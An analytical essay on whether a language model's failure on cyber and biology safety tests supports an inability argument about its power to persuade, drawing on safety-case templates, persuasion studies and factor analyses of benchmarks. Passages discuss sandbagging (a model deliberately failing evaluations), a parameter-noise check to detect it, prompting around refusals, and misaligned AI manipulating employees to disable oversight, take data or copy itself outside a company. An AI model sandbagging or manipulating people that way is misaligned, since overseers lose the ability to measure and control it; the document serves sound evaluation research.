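# Whether a language model's failure on technical tests says anything about its power to persuade

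## Inability arguments and the tests behind them

Before a company releases a new large language model, it usually tests whether the model could help someone cause a catastrophe. Many of these tests involve technical work, such as breaking into computers, troubleshooting laboratory procedures in biology and chemistry, or carrying out long software projects without human help. When a model does badly, its developer may cite the failure as evidence that it is safe to release. But a model can also do harm by influencing people, and failure at technical work may have no bearing on its ability to do that.

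Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a recent example of such testing. Meta built the relatively small model to write and reason about code. Evaluators tested it on ten practice machines from Hack The Box, a hacking training website, and it compromised none of them. They had told it which kinds of vulnerability were present, and whenever it failed an intermediate step, they gave it the answer and let it try the next one. Three other openly available models also compromised none of the machines. In biology and chemistry, Meta's model scored at or below the level of the same three. Meta concluded that release was unlikely to add meaningfully to cyber, chemical or biological risk, given the models anyone can already download, and made the model openly available.

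Meta tested the model's capability in two domains, and persuasion was not one of them. The results therefore contain no direct evidence on whether the model could talk an employee out of a password or argue voters into a false belief. Concluding from them that the model cannot cause a catastrophe would go much further than Meta's claim, which compares the model with existing ones, and would overlook every harm a model could cause by influencing people.

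### Safety cases and the inability argument

A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that an AI system, used in a particular setting, does not pose an unacceptable risk. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and aviation, rail and defence use it too. Buhl, Sett and colleagues explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that the developer has to supply more than reassuring test results. The developer must also state what counts as safe enough, specify the conditions of use and explain why the evidence supports the conclusion, while the reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe until convinced otherwise. In their illustrative sketch, risk becomes unacceptable once the yearly probability of an event with a thousand or more deaths reaches one in ten million. That threshold applies whether the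 deaths follow from a hacked power station or a successful campaign of deception.

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort the available arguments into four categories and illustrate them with a robber and a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant who cannot walk. In a control argument, the robber could take the diamond but is in jail. In a trustworthiness argument, the robber is free and able to steal but firmly committed to obeying the law. In a deference argument, the owner accepts the word of a security manager whose judgement has earned trust, much as people might rely on a credible AI adviser that vouches for other systems.

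A developer who cites failed hacking tests is making an inability argument, the part of a safety case that claims the system could not cause the harm even if it tried. The claim must hold without safeguards, even if the developer gave the system away and users removed every restriction. Developers can make this argument without using the term. Buhl and colleagues observe that system cards, the documents that accompany many new models, arguably already contain inability arguments. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* goes further and treats inability as the implicit argument whenever anyone uses capability tests to show that a system is safe.

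### The cyber template, step by step

The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, worked with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, to produce a worked template for making the implicit argument explicit in one domain. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) start from the objective that the system pose no unacceptable risk overall, then divide that risk into domains such as cyber attack, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A complete safety case would have to show that the division misses no major domain and that several acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one. The template leaves that task out and covers only the cyber domain.

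The next step is to write down risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method of doing harm and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert (such as a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend) uses the system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The worry is that the system might raise this person's ability to that of someone with one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the "easiest" risk models, which require the least sophisticated abilities, reasoning that a system that fails there is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This method misses entirely new types of attack, so they propose monitoring for those after release.

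Evaluators cannot test a model on a real electricity grid, so they choose proxy tasks that they can run safely and on which success should correlate with success at the real task. The template has two sets of proxy tasks, one for discovering vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. The developer must justify the choice of tasks with expert opinion or by measuring how people of different skill levels score on them. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that a company that wants to release its system has a reason to pick tasks on which the system does badly.

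A score below the threshold supports an inability argument only if the model performed as well as it can. The evaluators may have given it poor prompts or too few tools, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) shows how large the error can be. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software flaw. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it had several. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a failed test never sets an upper limit on what a model can do. Clymer and colleagues are less pessimistic. They argue that a developer can show a margin of safety if the model also fails easier versions of the task. That seems reasonable for very weak models, but less so for a model that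 already completes many of the intermediate steps.

If all of this holds, the developer can reason from the test results to the overall conclusion. The system scored below the threshold on the proxy tasks, so it cannot do what the risk model describes. The same is true for the other risk models on the list, so the system poses no unacceptable risk from known types of cyber attack.

The conclusion reaches no further than the list. Call the list *R*. The tests support the statement that the system can carry out no member of *R*. To get from there to "the system cannot cause a catastrophe", a developer needs another premise:

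> Every route to catastrophe either belongs to *R* or demands at least as much ability as some member of *R*.

A score on a hacking task can't establish this premise. The advice to test the easiest risk models doesn't help much either, because it assumes that all risk models can be ranked on a single scale of difficulty. That may be roughly right for hacking tasks, but it is much less clear that persuading a stranger in conversation and exploiting a flaw in a program's memory belong on the same scale. Finding out requires evidence about how the two abilities correlate across models.

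Even within the cyber domain, technical tests can miss the ability to persuade. Goemans and colleagues list spear phishing as a method of attack and define it as using personal information to manipulate a person into revealing something sensitive. Their worked example has no proxy task for it, so a system could fail both of the example's task sets and still write excellent phishing messages. The template is openly illustrative and leaves room for further branches, so this omission isn't a flaw. Developers could give spear phishing its own proxy tasks, and they could write an inability argument for manipulation itself, using persuasion tests instead of hacking tests. But someone has to add these branches, and Clymer and colleagues accept that the people who draw up lists of threats will inevitably miss some.

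### What technical tests make a model do

Cyber tests range from multiple-choice questions to simulated attacks. In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to find a weakness in a computer system and use it to retrieve a hidden string of characters, the flag. Grading is simple because graders only check whether the model produced the string. Such tasks test skills one at a time, so the AI Security Institute also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must chain many steps together. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, and the Institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack, which involves reconnaissance, exploitation, credential theft, movement between machines, and finally the removal of data from a protected database.

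The strongest models no longer fail this test. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. The Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and also finished a second range. Inability arguments about hacking therefore apply mainly to weaker models, such as small ones that a company wants to release openly. The ranges also begin after the attacker has gained initial access to the network. Phishing would happen before that point, so even a complete run doesn't measure a model's ability to write phishing messages.

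In the biology tests, the model mostly answers questions. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, explaining unexpected experimental results, and supplying the tacit knowledge that scientists gain from lab work. Another test covered planning biological attacks. They compared the scores with those of human experts where they could.

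Tests of autonomy measure how much work a model can complete without help. METR, a research non-profit, gives models software tasks and estimates the longest task they can finish at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing whether a model can use a browser to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, as a simpler proxy for whether it might support itself on the internet.

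### What a persuasion test makes a model do

Persuasion is an intentional attempt to change someone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour through communication. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues divide it into rational persuasion, which openly uses arguments and evidence, and manipulation, which covertly exploits or bypasses a person's reasoning and includes deception, the planting of false beliefs. They admit that the two are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach, for example, may cite sound research on exercise and shame a client about their body in the same conversation. The distinction also doesn't separate harmless influence from harmful influence, because honest arguments can lead a person who lacks some crucial fact into a bad decision.

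In a persuasion test, the model tries to persuade a person or simulated person, called the persuadee. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant first rated a belief about public policy, finance or health on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then chatted with the model for at least five exchanges while it argued for one side, following instructions hidden from the participants. A control group instead turned over static information cards that also favoured one side. Everyone then rated the belief again and made two decisions, one about committing to an action in principle and one about committing money.

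The score on a capture-the-flag task depends on the model and the machine it attacks, while the result of a persuasion test depends on changes in people's minds, which evaluators can see only as a difference between groups. Akbulut and colleagues argue for this reason that a benchmark of model outputs alone cannot measure successful manipulation. A model may also shift opinion a little or a lot, so evaluators must decide how large a shift would matter before they can say that a model failed. A test with real people also costs far more to repeat than an automated hacking task, which evaluators can run ten times against every new model.

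### Capability profiles and two meanings of "decoupling"

Because the tests demand different skills, a model's results form a capability profile, the pattern of its strengths and weaknesses across different kinds of task. Part of that profile comes from post-training, which follows a model's initial training on a large body of text and shapes how it answers and what it refuses. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on one set of free-response biology questions because it refused to answer them. After Wallace and colleagues trained it to comply and to do better at biology, it beat the human experts on the same questions. They also trained it on hacking, and they expected gains in the chosen areas without a dramatic change in general ability. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that, on this evidence, the company's advisers judged that even a determined attacker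 could not bring the model up to its "High" level of danger. The exercise examined the worst case in biology, chemistry and cyber attack, but did not include training the model to be as persuasive as possible.

People who call social and technical skills "decoupled" may mean that the two vary independently across models, so how well a model hacks doesn't help predict how well it persuades. Or they may mean that one skill becomes dangerous before the other. Neither claim implies the other, but both cast doubt on the inference that a model is safe because it fails technical tests.

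A model can lack dangerous hacking ability and still be a dangerous persuader, even if the two skills correlate perfectly. Suppose general capability runs from 0 to 10 and both skills rise exactly in step with it, but persuasion becomes dangerous at level 4 and hacking at level 7. A model at level 5 would then be dangerous at persuasion but not at hacking. The two skills could also vary independently while every existing model remains far below the dangerous level in both.

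The two claims also require different evidence. Researchers can test whether the skills vary independently by scoring many models on both kinds of test and comparing the rankings. To find out which skill becomes dangerous first, they also need to know how persuasive a model must be to do serious harm, which depends on how many people it reaches and what it persuades them to do.

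## What would let a technical failure count as evidence about persuasion

A failed hacking test is evidence that a model cannot persuade only if poor persuaders are more likely to fail it than good ones. If both are equally likely to fail, even a very low score has no bearing on persuasion. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) applied this standard to Google DeepMind's published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro by asking whether each test result was more likely if the claim it was meant to support was true than if it was false.

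A developer could try to meet the standard with any of three arguments. Persuasion might require technical skill, in which case a model without it can't persuade anyone. Both skills might depend on a shared general ability, in which case a model that is weak at one is probably weak at the other. Or the harm might require both skills, in which case a persuasive model that can't hack still can't cause it.

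### Technical skill as a requirement

If persuasion required technical skill, one failed test would show that a model couldn't persuade, provided the model had done its best. But a single model that failed the technical tests and still changed people's minds would refute that requirement. Most people who persuade for a living couldn't find a flaw in how a program handles memory, though this isn't quite conclusive for language models, which acquire their skills differently. Finding many models that are bad at both wouldn't establish the requirement either, because very weak models are bad at almost everything. The developer would have to explain which step in persuading someone requires the skill that the hacking test measures.

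A weaker version of the claim is surely true, since a model that can't follow an instruction or keep track of a conversation will fail at both hacking and persuasion. But hacking tests require much more than these basic skills, so failing them doesn't show that a model lacks the basics.

DeepMind's safety case depended on the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could do severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals only if it had both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances. Barrett and colleagues looked for severe harms that had happened without any stealth and found two clear ones. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed bad code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over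 $460 million. These accidents show that access to an important system can be enough to cause severe harm when ordinary controls fail. That weakens the claim that such harm requires exceptional stealth, although accidents don't show that a model would cause it on purpose.

The argument from harms that need both skills is more modest. Suppose a plan requires a model to win an employee's trust and then break into the company's network by itself. A model that can't break in can't complete the plan, however persuasive it is. The developer doesn't need to know how the two skills correlate, but does need evidence that persuasion alone wouldn't do the damage and that nobody else could supply the technical part. A criminal who already knows how to move through a network may only want help obtaining a password. Some influence operations probably also need technical work, but a failed hacking test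 rules out only those in which the model must do that work.

### A shared general ability

The argument from shared ability is the most plausible of the three, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. Some evidence suggests that the pattern extends to social tasks. In *Benchmark^2* (2026), a test of emotional understanding and a test of following instructions ranked models in much the same order. Neither finding is about persuasion, but both make it reasonable to ask how much we could learn from a technical score if persuasion followed the same pattern.

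Put both skills on scales where the average model scores 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Assume that the scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*. For a model with technical score *a*, the expected persuasive skill is then

> *r* × *a*,

and the persuasive skill of models with that technical score varies around this value with variance 1 − *r*². The chance that such a model is an above-average persuader is

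> Φ(*ra* / √(1 − *r*²)),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*.

Suppose a model scores one standard deviation below average on technical tests. If the correlation between technical and persuasive skill is 0.9, its expected persuasive skill is 0.9 standard deviations below average, with a standard deviation of 0.44 around that estimate. To be an above-average persuader, the model would have to exceed its expected skill by about two of these smaller standard deviations, which happens 2% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, its expected skill is 0.5 standard deviations below average, the standard deviation around that is 0.87, and the chance rises to 28%. With a correlation of 0.25, the chance is 40%, not far from the 50% a developer would have assumed without running any tests.

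These figures make the inference look too strong, because they assume that the developer knows the model's score. Knowing only that the model failed is much less informative. If the pass mark is one standard deviation above average, 84% of models fail, including many that are quite capable. The table gives the chances for both situations. Its last column relates to a separate problem, that a below-average persuader may still be dangerous.

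| Correlation between the skills | Above-average persuader, if the technical score is −1 | Above-average persuader, if the model failed a test with a pass mark of +1 | Persuasive skill above −1.5, if the technical score is −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 41% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 41% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 44% | 88% |
| 0.25 | 40% | 47% | 90% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 93% |

Even if the correlation were perfect, a model that failed the hard test would have a 41% chance of being an above-average persuader. Failing an easy test is far more informative. If the pass mark is −1, a model that fails has a 20% chance of being an above-average persuader at a correlation of 0.5, and less than 1% at 0.9. A developer who wants to learn about persuasion from technical results should therefore report how badly the model failed and whether it also failed easier tasks.

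### Why a high correlation is not enough

A model that is worse than average at persuasion could still be dangerous, since persuasion may become dangerous at a lower level of ability than hacking. Suppose the danger threshold is 1.5 standard deviations below average for persuasion and 1 above average for hacking. If technical and persuasion scores were perfectly correlated, a model that scored 1 standard deviation below average on technical tests would be 2 standard deviations short of the hacking threshold but half a standard deviation past the persuasion threshold.

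The inference fails whatever the correlation is. If the correlation is 0, the model has a 93% chance of being past the persuasion threshold, because most models are. The chance is 88% at a correlation of 0.5 and 100% at 1, and it never falls below about 87%.

At a correlation of 0.9, the model would have to score about −2.5 on the technical tests for the developer to be 95% confident that it is below the persuasion threshold. Fewer than 1% of models score that low. At a correlation of 0.5, the model would have to score −5.8, which no real model is likely to do.

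With different thresholds, the inference can be sound. If persuasion also became dangerous only at +1, a model with a technical score of −1 would have about a 4% chance of being dangerous at a correlation of 0.5, and almost none at 0.9. So a developer who knew that dangerous persuasion takes as much general ability as dangerous hacking could learn a lot from a bad technical result. The thresholds in these examples are invented, and the argument depends on them at least as much as on the correlation.

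A danger threshold also has to refer to something in the world, such as how many people the model can bring to act against their interests. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that a small step in a benchmark score may correspond to a large step in capability, or the reverse. Standard deviations have a further drawback, because they describe a model's place among other models. When stronger models come out, an old model's standing falls, but it can still persuade the same people as before. A developer therefore can't set the threshold at −1.5 standard deviations once and keep using it.

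### Which models the correlation comes from

A developer would normally apply the correlation from a study of many models to a new model. That works only if the new model resembles the ones in the study.

Suppose the study covers everything from tiny models to the best available, and the developer wants to compare a few of the best. Psychologists know the resulting problem as restricted range. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give the example of Austrian medical schools, which admit students on the basis of an entrance examination. The schools can compare examination results with later success only among the students they admitted. Those students all did well in the examination, so the correlation comes out lower than it would if everyone had got in. A formula by the psychologist Robert Thorndike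 estimates the full correlation *ρ* from the correlation *r* in the selected group:

> *ρ* = (*S*/*s*)*r* / √(1 + *r*²(*S*²/*s*² − 1)).

Here *S* is the standard deviation of examination scores among all applicants and *s* is the standard deviation among those admitted.

The same formula can be run backwards to estimate the correlation among the strongest models. If technical scores are normally distributed, the top tenth of models would have only 41% of the full spread in scores. A correlation of 0.9 across all models would shrink to 0.65 within that group, and a correlation of 0.5 would shrink to 0.23. The formula assumes that an extra point of technical skill predicts the same gain in persuasion at every level, so the correlation shrinks only because the best models differ less in technical skill and other differences between them count for more. A low correlation among leading models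 is therefore weak evidence that the two skills are unrelated in general. Technical scores are also a poor guide to which of three leading models persuades best, even if the correlation across all models is high.

*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) compared dozens of benchmarks with results up to January 2024. It found that two benchmarks could agree well over a wide range of models but poorly over the top few, and that benchmarks almost never agreed on the top three. It recommends comparing benchmarks on at least ten models, drawn at random from the whole range. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) estimates that even with fifteen models, the standard error of a rank correlation is about 0.27 when the true correlation is near zero. A measured correlation of 0.5 would then be less than two standard errors from zero.

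Selecting models on overall quality can make unrelated skills appear negatively correlated. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* (Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2017) simulated 1,000 applicants whose test scores and school grades were unrelated. The simulated school admitted the 20% with the highest sum of the two. Among those admitted, the correlation was −0.71, because anyone with poor grades needed an excellent test score to get in. Similarly, a researcher who studied only the top models on a leaderboard that averages social and technical tasks could find a trade-off between the two skills, even if none existed among models in general.

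Other biases make skills look more closely linked than they are. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that models are not independent draws from a population, because developers design each one to improve on earlier ones. Later models therefore tend to be better at everything. Suppose there are equal numbers of old and new models, with no relation between hacking and persuasion within either group. If the new models are better at both by four within-group standard deviations, the correlation across the combined set is 0.8. A technical score then indicates little beyond whether a model is old or new. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, similarly warns that its own benchmark correlations tend to be higher when the models span many years.

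This matters a lot for small open models, which are among the most likely to fail technical tests today. A small model released this year may have the same hacking score as a large model from several years ago, but its post-training was probably quite different, and it may be more persuasive. The correlation among recent models would be more relevant, but there are fewer of them to study. In Krakauer's data, the average correlation between four benchmarks fell from 0.90 among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 0.43 in the newest period, but that period contained only four models, too few to show that abilities are really becoming less correlated.

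Statisticians can correct a correlation for a restricted range of scores if they know how much scores vary in the full population. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* explains why this is hard for employers, who rarely have test results for everyone who might have applied. With language models, it isn't even clear what the full population is. It could be every model ever released, this year's models, or models of similar size, and each choice may give a different correlation.

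Noise in the persuasion test can also hide a real link. If half the variance in persuasion scores were noise, a true correlation of 0.9 between the technical score and persuasive skill would be measured as 0.64, so the technical score would be a better guide to persuasive skill than the measured correlation suggested. Noise in the technical test does weaken the evidence, because the developer has only the noisy score to go on.

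Special training is harder to correct for. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low on its index of general capability and still be very capable in their own domain. The model in the earlier example had a technical score of −1, and the correlation was 0.9. If someone trained it to persuade and raised its persuasive skill by one standard deviation, its chance of being an above-average persuader would rise from 2% to 59%, while its hacking score would stay the same. Nobody could predict this change from the correlation among general-purpose models. Anyone can train an open model further, so its developer has to consider what others might train it to do.

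Specialisation can also strengthen the developer's case. Meta's focus on code in its Code World Model should have raised the model's technical scores above what its general ability would predict. Its failure at hacking is therefore stronger evidence of fairly low general ability than the same failure would be in a model built for conversation. But this doesn't show how much general ability dangerous persuasion requires.

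### An inability argument about manipulation itself

A developer can avoid most of these problems by testing whether the model can manipulate people. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) describes how to build an inability argument for a model that a company uses internally and that might try to manipulate its employees. The paper separates direct evidence, in which the model tries to manipulate people and fails, from indirect evidence that it lacks some ability it would need to manipulate them.

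For direct evidence, evaluators place the model in situations close to its intended use, give it a reason to manipulate human participants and measure how often it succeeds. Comparing its success rate with that of human manipulators helps show whether the rate is significant. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest an example standard of 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task, which would take thousands of attempts per task to meet. The tasks should cover many settings and many kinds of people, since a model that can't manipulate one group may do better with another.

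Post-training usually discourages manipulation, so a model may fail a test because it refuses. To find out what it can do, evaluators can test a version that never learned to refuse, train the model to manipulate, or use prompts that get around its refusals. When Dassanayake and colleagues wrote, existing tests covered simpler situations, and nobody had tested whether a model could manipulate people in order to disable oversight, obtain sensitive data or copy itself outside the company.

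One proposal for indirect evidence starts with three abilities. The first is situational awareness, which here includes knowing how the company is organised, which employees have administrative privileges and where the model's own files are stored. The second is strategic planning, the ability to make a plan, adapt it after setbacks and pursue it across separate conversations. The third is theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel, and to predict how they will react. A developer would measure each ability with benchmarks and set cautious thresholds that allow for improvements after release, such as better tools or further training.

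Hacking and laboratory biology are not on this list. Strategic planning overlaps most with technical tests, since a long software project or a 32-step attack on a simulated network also requires a model to plan and recover from mistakes. This overlap is probably the best argument for treating a technical failure as evidence about manipulation. If a model loses track of its goal halfway through every long task, it may well be unable to run a months-long campaign to win over an employee. But the developer would have to show that the model failed because it planned badly, not because it knew too little about networks. Even then, the failure would be little evidence about how well the model persuades in a single conversation.

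Dassanayake and colleagues note that strengths in some areas can make up for weaknesses in others. A model with a sophisticated theory of mind but limited planning might still manipulate people effectively in short interactions. Thresholds for each ability would have to allow for such combinations. They also regard indirect arguments as generally weaker than direct ones, because the indirect ones assume that the list covers every way a model could manipulate someone. Developers should rely on direct evidence where they can and supplement it with indirect evidence.

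Lists of the preconditions for deception differ. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) groups them under perceiving, planning and performing. It has situational awareness, planning and theory of mind, but adds others, including persuasion and tool use. If persuasion is a separate ability, a model could do badly on the other items and still be good at persuading. Including tool use makes the list overlap more with what technical tests measure, but a model doesn't need tools to deceive someone in a chat window.

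Barrett and colleagues' review of DeepMind's safety case gives some idea of how much support tests for prerequisite abilities provide in practice. They judged that the results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack such stealth in actual use. They reached the same two judgments about situational awareness. They also observed that developers want some of these abilities in their products. Situational awareness makes a model more useful, so a company whose safety case depends on its absence is also working to develop it, which weakens the case. The same is presumably true of planning and of understanding what a user wants.

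Sandbagging, or failing a test on purpose, is a particular worry here because, as Dassanayake and colleagues point out, deceiving evaluators about one's abilities is itself a form of manipulation. One check they describe is to add random noise to the model's parameters. A model that lacks an ability should get gradually worse, whereas a sandbagging model often improves at first because the noise disrupts the sandbagging. Developers who cite failed hacking tests have reason to run this check too. If a model failed those tests on purpose to seem harmless, its failure would be evidence that it can manipulate people.

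## How benchmark scores group together, and where social skills fall

If social and technical skill both depend on a general ability, a model's technical scores help predict its social skill. How well they predict it depends on how strongly each kind of test score correlates with the general ability. Researchers usually estimate this with factor analysis, a statistical method psychologists developed after noticing that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

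### Factor analysis in a small example

Factor analysis starts from a table of scores with one row per model and one column per test. The researcher calculates the correlation between every pair of columns, then looks for a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that could have produced those correlations. If there is only one factor, a model's score on a test is

> score = *λ* × *g* + *e*.

Here *g* is the model's level on the factor, and *λ*, the loading, is how strongly the test score depends on it. The last term, *e*, covers everything specific to the test, such as a skill no other test requires, odd wording or luck. If all the scores are standardised and the *e* terms are unrelated, two tests with loadings *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ should correlate at *λ*₁ × *λ*₂.

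Suppose a hundred models take four tests: writing code, solving mathematics problems, naming the feelings of characters in a dialogue, and picking out sarcastic sentences. Their scores correlate as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | Coding | Mathematics | Feelings | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Mathematics | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Feelings | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.60 |
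| Sarcasm | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 1 |

Loadings of 0.9 for coding, 0.8 for mathematics, 0.7 for feelings and 0.6 for sarcasm reproduce five of the six correlations exactly. For example, coding and sarcasm should correlate at 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and they do. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance that the factor accounts for, which is 81% for coding and 36% for sarcasm. Studies report the average over all the tests, here 58%, as "variance explained". Since every test has a sizeable positive loading, researchers would call this a general factor.

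The loadings on the single factor imply a correlation of 0.42 between the feelings and sarcasm tests, but the actual correlation is 0.60, so these two tests share something that the coding and mathematics tests lack. A researcher could add a second factor and name it "social understanding", but that name would be an interpretation, because the calculation shows only that scores on the two tests rise and fall together. If both tests were multiple-choice and the other two weren't, the format might explain the extra correlation.

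If the researcher had left out the two social tests, coding and mathematics would still correlate at 0.72, whether the social tests' loadings were 0.7, zero or negative. A general factor found without social tests therefore cannot show whether, or how strongly, social skill loads on it.

### Three factors, then one

In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the performance of 29 language models, including versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks from HELM, a large public benchmark. Three factors accounted for 82% of the variance. The researchers interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text), based on which tasks loaded on each factor. The statistical fit was poor, as they expected with so few models, but a second analysis using methods better suited to small samples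 produced a similar grouping.

The factors also correlated with how developers had trained the models. Models tuned to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at predicting the next word (−0.50). Correlations among 29 models can't establish that the tuning caused either difference, but they raise the possibility that post-training improves one ability at the expense of another. That would make it harder to infer persuasive ability from technical scores.

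Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, had far more data. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies so that slightly altered versions of a popular model wouldn't count as separate evidence. This left 591 models. They chose 12 tests to represent four kinds of ability that psychologists distinguish in people. They found a general factor, which accounted for about 66% of the variance, and a smaller factor that combined specialised knowledge with reading and writing, rather than the four separate abilities they expected.

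The more recent analysis of 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* needed only one factor to reach 75%. All ten benchmarks had loadings above 0.76. The highest was 0.94, for a test of graduate-level science, followed by 0.93 and 0.92 for two coding tests. The loading was 0.83 for a test in which models work at a computer's command line.

The factors that Burnell and colleagues found were correlated, at 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning, so a researcher could describe much of the same data with a general factor above the three. The choice of tests also affects how many factors appear. HELM had several tests of next-word prediction, while the newer analysis had none. A set of hard questions in science, mathematics and coding is more likely to produce a single factor because the tests are more alike. These studies therefore don't show that models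 have become more uniform.

Percentages of variation explained aren't directly comparable across methods. Krakauer found that one component accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five academic and coding benchmarks. But he used principal component analysis, which, unlike factor analysis, has no separate term for variation specific to each test. Some of that variation can end up in the leading component and make it look larger.

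### How much of the general factor is size

Larger models tend to score higher on nearly everything, so a general factor may partly measure size. Kearns (2025) examined this in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles on which early models did no better than the average person. In a standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that all the factors explained together.

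Kearns then changed the method to let a model's size directly influence its level on each factor. The new version also replaced the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve, since multiple-choice scores flatten out near the guessing level at one end and near 100% at the other. With both changes, the analysis no longer produced one dominant factor but two large ones, with 41% and 36%, and a smaller one with 14%.

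The results don't fully support Kearns's interpretation that the original factor is largely a stand-in for size. When Kearns used the curve without adjusting for size, the three largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same split as with the adjustment, so the curve seems to have made most of the difference. Size also accounted for slightly less than half the variation in the original factor, leaving more than half to training data and other differences between models.

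In a simpler calculation from the same work, the average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. After Kearns removed the part of each score predicted by model size, it fell to 0.48, and a few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated. This also shows that models of the same size differ in ways that affect many tasks at once. For a small open model that fails technical tests, size alone is therefore a poor substitute for its scores.

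### What the general factor leaves over

Two tests can also be related in ways that the general factor doesn't explain. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found a single general factor on Hugging Face's second public leaderboard, but it left some correlations unexplained. For example, two tests of knowledge, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, were more closely related than the factor predicted. A model that did better on one than its general ability predicted tended to do better than predicted on the other too.

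The paper suggests that another leftover relationship may come from a trade-off in post-training, because some developers tune models to give short answers and follow instructions strictly while others favour open-ended reasoning. It also lists differences in test design as a possible cause. If the trade-off is real, it could affect persuasion, which usually requires more than a short, compliant answer.

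Krakauer's second component explained only 7% of the variance. It separated school arithmetic and short programming exercises from graduate science and competition mathematics, so even technical tests don't all measure the same thing. In his data, scores on the programming exercises had almost no correlation (0.04) with scores on MMLU-Pro, though that figure may come from only a handful of models.

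If a model fails a hacking test, what its developer can infer about its persuasive ability depends mainly on how strongly both skills are tied to the general factor. Suppose hacking had a loading of 0.9 on that factor and persuasion 0.8, with nothing else connecting them. The two would correlate at 0.72, and a model one standard deviation below average at hacking would have a 15% chance of being above average at persuasion. If persuasion had a loading of only 0.3, the correlation would be 0.27 and the chance would rise to 39%. Relationships between skills that the general factor doesn't explain matter more among the leading models, which differ less in general ability.

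### Capability tests agree, and safety tests often do not

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made a much broader comparison in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, which covered both what models can do and how they behave, and kept the 48 benchmarks that ranked models reliably. They then grouped these by what each was supposed to measure and checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked models in a similar order.

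Capability tests mostly ranked models in a similar order, whatever the tests were meant to measure. Models that ranked high on reasoning tests ranked about as high on knowledge tests as on other reasoning tests. Summarisation was the only exception. The pattern was the same for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

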